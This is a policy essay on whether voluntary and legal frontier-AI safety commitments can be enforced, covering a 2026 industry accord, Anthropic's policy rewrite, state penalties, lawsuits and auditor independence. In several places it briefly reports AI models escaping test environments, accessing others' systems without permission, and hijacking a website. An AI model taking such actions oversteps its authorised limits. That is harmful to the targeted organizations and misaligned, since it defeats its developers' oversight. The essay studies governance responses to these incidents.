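The clause about hacking followed several incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got onto the internet from a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

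These layers closely resemble the internal controls, internal audit, outside audit and audit committee of a listed company. But the accord has no counterpart to the PCAOB, and no executive has to certify anything. It also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, what the auditor must test, or whether the company must publish the result. No agency supervises compliance, and ignoring the accord carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

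Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. An evaluator might agree to examine very little, or might have helped design the controls under review. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from strict qualifications for its competitors, but the gap she describes is obvious from the text. The phrase "as intended" is also weak because the company decides what it intends.

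Near the end, the signatories write, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They add that they will carry out the steps whether or not the law requires it.

So far they have mostly agreed on dates. On 3 December, they met the administration's Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman. SpaceX took part as xAI's owner. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

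- By 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies set no date for the auditors to finish. The deadline for hiring them is a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so an auditor could start work without fixed standards to test against. The board meeting is only an aim, according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report should therefore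 appear at about the same time as the standards.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The accord is too recent to show whether companies keep promises that nobody can enforce. Anthropic's policy has a longer record. Williams and Freund recall that the company once publicly promised not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a rewritten policy without that commitment.

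Williams and Freund found other promises missing too. Anthropic had planned to protect the weights of its most dangerous future models from theft by hostile states, but now only recommends this to the industry as a whole. It also dropped its promise to write a case for the safety of any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It kept the safeguards it already had.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons for the change. The first is that the company's thresholds turned out much vaguer than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies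 finish. Second, the company argues that the political climate has turned against safety regulation. Third, it argues that it can't meet the most demanding requirements alone, citing a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, who stresses that he speaks only for himself, adds that the old promise was distorting the company's judgment. If Anthropic had concluded that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, possibly for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it did.

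This is the best evidence for the claim that costly consequences discourage honesty, and the company had imposed this consequence on itself. Dropping the consequence is one remedy, but outside assessment is another. The pressure arose because the people who assessed the danger worked for the company that would have to pause. An outside assessor with no stake in the next release would feel much less of it.

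In place of the pause commitment, Anthropic added three things:

- **Risk Reports** explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are, including some it uses only internally, and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. If the company changes a safeguard described in one report, it must keep track of any noteworthy change and generally explain it in a later one.
- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap** sets public goals, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behavior by staff or models. Anthropic grades its own progress and calls these goals "not hard commitments".
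- **External review** gives an outside expert a nearly unredacted Risk Report and asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice.

The external review is the most promising of these, but Anthropic requires it only when a report meets two conditions. The report must cover a model that could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, and its public version must have so much removed that readers can't judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review. Karnofsky defends the high threshold because he thinks suitable reviewers are scarce and an unreasonable one could do a lot of damage, though he would ideally have set it somewhat lower. METR reviewed part of one report in October.

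The policy also keeps some conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies.

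### Was it a broken promise?

The critic who replied to Karnofsky thinks so. Anthropic employees had told the critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, and that outsiders should hold it to its thresholds. The critic had warned that no fast-moving AI company could protect its weights from hostile states, and predicted that Anthropic would change its requirement to do so before having to meet it. Employees dismissed the warning.

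Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions, and that Anthropic had always said it might drop key promises if competitors didn't make similar ones. But he accepts that the company is responsible for giving people the impression of a firm commitment. This exception had also grown broader. Williams and Freund note that in 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onward, a competitor's weaker safeguards could be enough to trigger it.

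Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing anything like a Risk Report in return. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they would rather it admit this than leave in place a promise it didn't intend to honor.

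This defense of the rewrite is fair, but it weakens the case for voluntary promises. If informed readers never expected Anthropic to keep its most ambitious promise, enforcement would have deprived them of less than the original text suggests. A company might promise much less if its promises were legally binding, but those promises would be more believable.

### One company, two frameworks

Anthropic also provides a rare chance to compare what a company promises voluntarily with what it writes for the law. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic describes the two documents on its transparency page:

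| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To describe what Anthropic considers best practice | To comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements |
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | Cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation |
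| Other contents | Risk Reports, safety goals, and recommendations for the industry | Tiers for rating capabilities, protection of model weights, and responses to safety incidents |

Anthropic's compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than its voluntary policy, which suggests that legal force doesn't simply make companies promise less. The February rewrite removed radiological and nuclear risks from the voluntary policy, along with its references to cyber operations, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this. Anthropic still has to address those risks in the compliance framework, probably because the law names them.

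Anthropic put its promises to delay development and its most ambitious goals in its voluntary policy. This fits the argument that enforcement discourages strong promises. If these commitments were legally binding, a prosecutor could ask a judge to decide whether the company had a "significant lead". Anthropic gives a more innocent explanation, that it wants to keep the policy focused on the worst dangers instead of every legal obligation. SB 53 still forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, so a false Risk Report could be illegal even under a voluntary policy.

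### What the dates can show

Anthropic dropped the pause commitment about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the bill. His account is evidence against the suspicion that fear of a lawsuit drove the change, though a company with that fear might well move its riskiest promises out of its legal framework and then abandon them.

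Anthropic had also loosened its policy before any such law existed. On 14 May 2025, it decided that its ASL-3 security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under those measures. The company argued that the relevant threats didn't depend much on theft by insiders. That may be true, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic first applied it to a release.

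Other developers' frameworks changed in different directions:

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version | Legal duties by the later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: persuasion is one of the risks it tracks | April 2025: it stops tracking persuasion, and may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | None yet in force |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025: its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | September 2025: it adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | EU duties |
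| xAI | February 2025: a draft that covers only future models | August 2025: a finished framework, about three months later than promised | EU duties |
| Anthropic | May 2025: it implies that it will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable | February 2026: it drops the pause commitment | EU duties and SB 53 |

OpenAI weakened its framework before the law applied, while Google DeepMind and xAI expanded theirs afterwards. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation about two months after the European code of practice listed it as a risk that signatories must examine. Meta published its first framework in February 2025 but refused to sign the code that summer, citing legal uncertainty and requirements that it said went beyond the AI Act. This fits the idea that companies are more comfortable with promises they can't be sued over, although Meta still has to comply with the Act.

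Four pairs of documents can't establish a trend, and companies may have changed their wording early because they expected new laws. The Anthropic case is especially weak evidence about enforcement, because the policy the company rewrote was voluntary before and after the change. The case does show that competition and high costs can weaken a promise even without legal enforcement. A better test would be to track the documents that companies write to comply with the law. If Anthropic's compliance framework became vaguer with each revision while its voluntary policy stayed specific, that would be much stronger evidence that liability caused the vagueness.

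### Enforcing promises without shrinking them

Legislators could limit the chilling effect by setting minimum contents for every framework. If the law required four weeks of outside testing, a developer couldn't avoid the duty by promising to test "where appropriate". The compliance framework's longer list of risks suggests that legal minimums can work for the subjects a company must cover.

Requiring the safeguards themselves by law is harder. Karnofsky observes that legislators are much more willing to require what developers already do. Voluntary practice therefore has to come first, and the accord's sentence about codification could discourage it. A company that expects its voluntary audit to become the legal minimum has a reason to keep the audit modest, unless it wants the law to impose the same costs on its rivals.

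Another remedy is to require a company to give notice and reasons before it weakens a promise. SB 53 lets a developer publish a material change, with its justification, up to 30 days after making it. Anthropic's own rule is slightly stricter, requiring the company to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect. If the law had required 60 days' notice, Anthropic would have had to announce its weaker standard for insiders in March 2025, delay the May release of Claude Opus 4, or meet the old standard. Employees and customers would have had time to object, but the company could still have changed a bad rule.

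The law would need to let companies tighten safeguards immediately, but it isn't always clear which changes tighten them. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for automated research doesn't apply if AI progress is steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Readers could disagree about whether this corrected the threshold or weakened it. Requiring notice of every material change, with an exception for urgent new safeguards, would avoid having to decide in advance which kind of change each one is.

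Legislators could also protect companies that admit their mistakes. American pilots who accidentally break a safety rule can generally avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within ten days to a program run by NASA, although the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI developer could escape a penalty for an accidental breach if it reported the breach promptly, corrected it and kept the evidence. It would still face the full penalty if it hid the breach or ignored the same problem twice. Such a rule might have given OpenAI less reason to withhold details of incidents in which it lost control of its agents.

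The same protection could extend to ambitious goals. A developer that publicly aimed to block 998 of 1,000 dangerous requests would not be liable if it tried but blocked only 994, though it could be liable if it claimed to have blocked 998. This would tempt developers to call every promise a goal, so the protection should apply only to promises that go beyond the legal minimum.

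## Do disclosure and penalties change what companies do?

Zhu (2026, *Silent Revision*) found that Anthropic lists the changes across four versions of its compliance framework between December 2025 and July 2026 but has withdrawn the three earlier texts. Outsiders therefore can't compare the versions to see whether legal force has made the company's promises vaguer. Better evidence on disclosure comes from older laws in other industries, where researchers have had time to measure the effects.

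### Mines that had to report to investors

After the Upper Big Branch mine explosion, Congress added a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a law mostly about banks. It requires companies that file reports with the SEC and own American mines to list their serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their annual and quarterly reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must also file a Form 8-K. Investors could already find all this on the website of the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which typically posts inspection results within a day.

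The law therefore changed who was likely to notice information that was already public. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, found that citations, injuries and productivity all fell at the mines the law covered. The percentages below come from a working-paper version, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016), which used data from 2002 to 2013 to compare 2,726 mines whose owners had to report with 23,533 whose owners didn't. Relative to the second group, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent. At coal mines, the lost productivity raised labor costs by about 0.9 percent of revenue.

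Companies that report to the SEC and those that don't had followed similar trends for a decade, and they responded alike to a 2006 safety law that covered every mine. This makes it less likely that the SEC-reporting companies would have improved anyway. Minor citations also didn't rise, as they should have if inspectors had been downgrading serious violations once serious citations had to appear in financial reports.

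Investors seem to have noticed the filings. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41 percent around an imminent-danger filing. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much after a filing as when the order appeared only on the government website. Executives may have paid more attention as well, since they had to certify the reports that contained their safety records. The study can't establish how much investors' reactions and executives' attention each contributed.

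This is good evidence for putting safety information in securities filings. The mining rule also has no materiality threshold, so a company must report a serious citation even if no investor would care. A similar rule for AI could cover the near misses that ordinary securities disclosure leaves out.

But the mining companies were republishing the findings of federal inspectors, who visit every underground mine at least four times a year and issue citations for violating federal standards. An AI developer writes its own standard, runs most of the tests and describes the results itself. Mining injuries are also common enough for a researcher to detect a 13 percent fall, but a similar fall in AI catastrophes can't be measured because none have happened.

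### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City tried disclosure without regular inspections. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an annual independent audit for race and gender bias, post a summary and notify applicants.

About five months later, 155 students checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if the software's output counts for more than any other factor or overrules other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same product and reach different conclusions about whether they needed an audit. Outsiders can count the employers that complied but can't tell how many of the others were required to, a situation Wright and colleagues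 call "null compliance."

The published audits may also overrepresent good results. Nearly all reported that every group's selection rate was at least 80 percent of the top group's, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. An employer whose result fell below that had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to it.

New York City can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day under its AI hiring law, but it relied on complaints to find violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the state comptroller's December 2025 findings. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the responsible agency.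 The agency has since agreed to make most of the changes the comptroller's staff recommended.

Frontier AI laws avoid the worst of this because they define who is covered mainly by computing power and revenue. Only a handful of companies qualify, and a large developer can't easily claim to be exempt. But the company still decides whether a model has reached a threshold and whether an incident is serious enough to report. OpenAI made that kind of judgment when it said GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need extra safeguards. City officials had trouble checking short statistical reports, and a state attorney general's office would find it much harder to check a model's capacity for autonomous work.

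Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has also required companies, including frontier developers, to describe the data they use to train generative AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published documents, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), but readers learned little from them. OpenAI's document was short and no more specific than "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Google used one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube.

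### What frontier developers have done so far

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so their scores are a useful baseline. The lowest score was Cohere's, at 8 percent. The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, where the median company scored 20 percent and a company that matched the best company on each point would have scored 75 percent. Companies could close much of that gap without new science by appointing a risk officer or an internal audit team. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, which is harder to fix.

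One round of scores can't show whether a law changed anything. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also concludes that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers.

Zhu's study traces 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' documents. About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to a less prominent document. The developers also added 173 commitments. Additions and improvements together slightly outnumber the weakened commitments, though this count gives a promise to pause the same weight as a promise to publish a summary.

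Zhu also checked whether a reader could learn about each change from the developer's own account of the revision. In the eight revisions with such an account, developers left out 30 percent of material changes and only hinted at another 34 percent, for example by mentioning a type of commitment without explaining how it had changed. They left out or only hinted at 70 percent of the changes that weakened a promise, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for instance, had illustrated its threshold for AI-accelerated research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. It dropped both the number and the dates in a revision that it said had "sharpened" its capability levels.

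SB 53's duty to justify material changes doesn't seem to have helped so far. Developers omitted or only hinted at 60 percent of changes in three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in five revisions afterwards. That is far too few revisions to attribute the difference to the law, and the figures depend on judgment calls. AI models did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Still, Zhu's proposed remedy would take little work. Developers would have to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would show every edit, and Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions.

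None of this shows whether companies follow their written commitments. At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. KQED points out that the law exempts safety evaluations from incident reporting, so officials can't know how often models have gone rogue at companies that haven't disclosed it.

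Publicity has brought out some information that the law didn't. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed further incidents. But Mission Local describes a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

### What a violation costs

Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. The table compares the maximum penalties with revenue at that rate.

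| Law | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | 16 minutes |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | 16 minutes, then 48 |
| Illinois act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | 16 minutes, then 48 |
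| European Union: AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | 11 days |

Illinois's framework and audit requirements don't start until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In California, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million during the negotiations over SB 53, according to a California Assembly analysis.

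State fines could add up because the maximum applies to each violation. If a developer skipped a promised test for ten releases and a judge counted each as a separate violation, it could owe $10 million in California. For Anthropic, that is less than three hours of revenue. If its revenue continued at that pace for a full year, the European maximum would be about $980 million, though a minor breach would draw a much smaller fine.

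Whether a fine deters a company depends on what it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose Anthropic could release a model a week early by skipping a test, and doing so would raise that week's revenue by 10 percent, or $63 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't change the decision, even if the company were certain to pay it. The maximum European fine would change it if the company saw more than about a 6.5 percent chance of paying it.

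A violation can also cost a company money through shareholder suits and lost customers. Imminent-danger filings reduced the market value of mine owners by an average of 0.41 percent. The same drop at a $1 trillion company would cost its shareholders $4.1 billion, but nobody has yet shown that investors would react that way to a skipped AI test.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports on models they use internally, because the reports leave a written record that regulators can use if the claims turn out to be false. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that someone will discover the false claims. At a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected cost of a $1 million fine is $100,000, which may be less than a developer saves by skipping a test.

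### Who can act, and how fast

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, almost four months after the disclosure. That is quick for a state lawsuit, but filing only starts a case, and a developer can release several models in four months.

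Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* also reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide inquiry, and that attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, are seeking information from OpenAI about the hack. The European Commission could move faster, because it can demand documents and order changes without first winning a lawsuit.

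Private enforcement is weaker. The Illinois and New York laws bar private suits over violations, as Wilson Sonsini notes, and California leaves penalties to its attorney general. Shareholders usually can't sue until they have lost money. Whistleblowers covered by SB 53 can sue if their employer retaliates against them. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that once the employee proves retaliation contributed to the employer's decision, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons. A court order protecting the employee stays in force during an appeal. But the judge in such a suit would rule on how the company treated the employee, and couldn't order the company to run a test the employee had complained about.

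### Suits under older laws

Most lawsuits over AI safety so far rely on consumer-protection and public-nuisance laws that long predate frontier AI. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes several of these cases. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds details of what California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants.

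| Who sued | Main allegations | What they want | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, in June | OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed children | A ban on developing new models without outside oversight | Motion for the ban pending since September |
| Eight states, in October | ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others | Financial penalties, and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | Newly filed |
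| California, in November | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public | $2,500 per violation, surrender of profits, monitoring and secure test environments | Newly filed |
| Four nonprofits, in November | Five developers are knowingly building systems they can't control | A ban on further development of the most advanced models | Newly filed |

The nonprofits Alliance for Secure AI, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and Heat Initiative are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Their case may fail because California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property through the conduct they complain about. The attorney general doesn't have to show any such loss.

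These older laws have some advantages over SB 53. They don't require 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and they apply to accidents during testing. Even the $2,500 penalty could exceed SB 53's maximum, because California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each consumer a company misled. If a judge counted 100,000 violations, the penalty could reach $250 million.

The drawback is that judges would have to write the safety rules. A judge could order OpenAI to isolate its test environment, and an engineer could check whether it had done so. But an order to make a model "aligned with human values" would be nearly impossible to enforce, because there is no accepted test for alignment. A detailed safety framework would help, since a judge could order the company to follow specific steps it had already said were feasible.

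### Federal attempts to override state law

State penalties deter companies only if the laws stay in force. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order meant to discourage states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes it as a threat to SB 53. The order directed federal lawyers to challenge such laws in court and used federal funding to pressure states, though an executive order can't repeal a state law. Bonta's office counts three federal attempts to block state regulation and opposed all of them.

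Congress could override the states directly, and the effect would depend largely on whether it set a minimum or a maximum. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks it would make a good national standard. Illinois could keep its audits if Congress adopted SB 53 as a minimum, but would lose them if Congress made it a maximum. No state could then respond to the next Hugging Face attack with a stricter law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the states have mostly passed modest bills that mirror what the industry already does, so a maximum based on them could freeze current practice.

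Representative Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would set only a federal minimum, but her Republican co-author hasn't yet agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Congress would also need to decide whether to protect suits under general consumer and nuisance law. A federal maximum that also blocked those suits would remove the main tools states have used against OpenAI.

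### Orders, market access and personal liability

An order that delays a release can cost a developer much more than a state fine. In the example of the model that raises revenue by 10 percent, a 30-day delay would cost Anthropic about $270 million. The order would also keep the model from customers until the company fixed the problem, whereas a company that pays a fine can keep selling. But to prevent accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face, a court or regulator would need to control how the company tests and uses models internally.

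One case is suggestive. After Florida asked for its ban in September, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. No court had ordered the pause. OpenAI was also under investigation elsewhere and had its own safety problems to deal with, so the pause can't be attributed to Florida's request.

Losing access to a market would be an even stronger threat. If a developer earned $30 billion a year, a fifth of it in Europe, withdrawing all its models there would cost it $500 million a month. The Commission can order this, but would probably hesitate to withdraw models that hospitals and businesses rely on every day. Companies know this, so the threat is less credible for a missed deadline or a badly documented test. Smaller steps, such as an order to repeat a test before the next release, are more credible threats because they are easier to use.

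The three state laws fine the company, but personal liability could send executives to prison, which they can't treat as a business expense. If executives had to certify that the company had followed its framework, they would take a greater risk by approving a release when they knew that staff had skipped a test. They might also avoid finding out about skipped tests, unless they had to certify that they had checked. Prosecutors would need evidence of what the executive knew and whether the test took place, and most of that evidence would be inside the company.

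## Can auditors paid by the companies they audit be trusted?

An outside auditor could collect that evidence. But under the Illinois act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be less thorough.

Keller Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that auditors competing for developers' business would do the minimum the government required and then try to beat one another on speed and price. Customers who buy access to an AI model might not object, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. They might prefer a lightly audited developer that ships features sooner, whereas someone who buys a building wants a strict fire inspection because they lose the building if it burns.

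Scholl also doubts that penalties would deter a lenient auditor. An accounting firm that had audited FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the account for five more years. If a critical report carries a 40 percent chance of losing the account, it costs the auditor $2 million on average. A lenient report with a 10 percent chance of coming to light and bringing a $745,000 fine costs an average of $74,500.

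The risk of damaging their reputation gives auditors a reason not to favor the companies that pay them. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its clients after the scandal. But Scholl writes that governments have since avoided putting any large accounting firm out of business because so few are left.

### Rating agencies before 2008

Scholl's main example is the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans into bonds and paid an agency to rate them. If an analyst thought a bond didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. The agencies had government approval, as licensed AI verifiers would. But they collected their fees immediately, while any penalties came years later and never threatened their survival.

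This history alone doesn't prove that the payments caused the bad ratings, since nearly everyone misjudged the housing market. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites better evidence from the economists Strobl and Xia, who in 2011 compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

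### What audits of internal controls catch

Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, but they work under much tighter rules than the rating agencies did. The closest precedent for auditing a safety framework is the reporting on internal controls required by section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Ideally, these reports would expose a weak control before it led to a false number in the accounts.

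Auditors paid by the companies they audit often fail to get weak controls reported. *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) studied companies that had to correct their published accounts and whose errors could be linked to weak controls. Only 32.4 percent had reported a weakness while the accounts were wrong, and the share fell over time. Companies were less likely to report one if they needed outside capital, paid their auditor more for other services, or used one of the largest audit firms.

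More recent figures are no better. Cunningham (2025) told Congress in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* that between 2013 and 2022, only 8 to 26 percent of the control reports that preceded a major correction mentioned the relevant problem. In another 50 to 60 percent of cases, the problem was mentioned only after the correction.

Both sets of figures show that a clean report on controls is weak reassurance. They don't measure how many errors the audits prevented, because they cover only companies whose accounts went wrong and leave out those that found a weak control and fixed it in time.

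Honest reporting can also backfire. *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (Global Compliance News, 2015) describes a later study by Rice, Weber and a colleague of 659 companies that corrected their accounts between 2004 and 2010. The 134 that had reported weak controls beforehand were more likely to face penalties, the American Accounting Association reports. One explanation is that a company that has disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that it didn't know about it. An AI developer that let its auditor write frankly about an unguarded override would run the same risk.

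Research on the act as a whole is more favorable. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 papers and found surveys in which informed people credited the act with better financial reporting. The act's costs were substantial and fell hardest on small companies, but declined over time. According to The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), the review also found it hard to prove that the act had done more good than harm overall.

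Cunningham, who wants Congress to exempt more companies from the control audit, judges the record more harshly. He points out that corrections are still common, with 479 in 2024. But that is down nearly three-quarters from 1,788 in 2006, a much larger fall than in the number of listed companies. The 2006 peak may partly reflect old errors that the new controls revealed. He also cites a study of companies just above and just below the size at which the control audit becomes compulsory. Those subject to the audit relied less on the accounting adjustments that managers can use to make profits look better.

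Compliance now costs a company $1.6 million and takes 11,800 hours a year on average, according to a survey Cunningham quotes. That cost is a real burden for a small manufacturer, but Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than half an hour. An AI audit would probably cost more, since the auditor would need scarcer experts.

### Who checks the auditors

The PCAOB publishes its inspection results for each audit firm. An audit counts as deficient if the inspectors conclude that the auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report these rates for the six largest firms:

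| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB found deficiencies in 39 percent of the audits it reviewed across all inspected firms in 2024. This rate doesn't describe the typical audit, because inspectors mostly pick riskier ones. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte. Still, inspectors repeatedly found that auditors had too little evidence for opinions that clients had paid for and investors had relied on.

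The latest figures may be too good. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, notes in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) that the combined rate for the Big Four (the first four firms in the table) fell from 20 percent to 8 percent in one year. He puts the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The board dated all four firms' reports the same day the year before, but this time it spread the dates over nine weeks. Since firms can challenge findings before publication, he suspects the board removed some.

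Kramer admits this is speculation about a confidential process. EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. BDO's rate also fell sharply, and the decline began before the board changed, which suggests at least some of the improvement is real.

His suspicion is plausible because the board has weakened. The House passed a bill in 2025 that would have abolished it, though the Senate removed that part. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, and the new chairman spent forty years at EY, according to the SEC (2026). Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that in June the board proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. In August it planned to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate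 and other offices*). National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) speculates that the SEC may also take over most of the board's enforcement.

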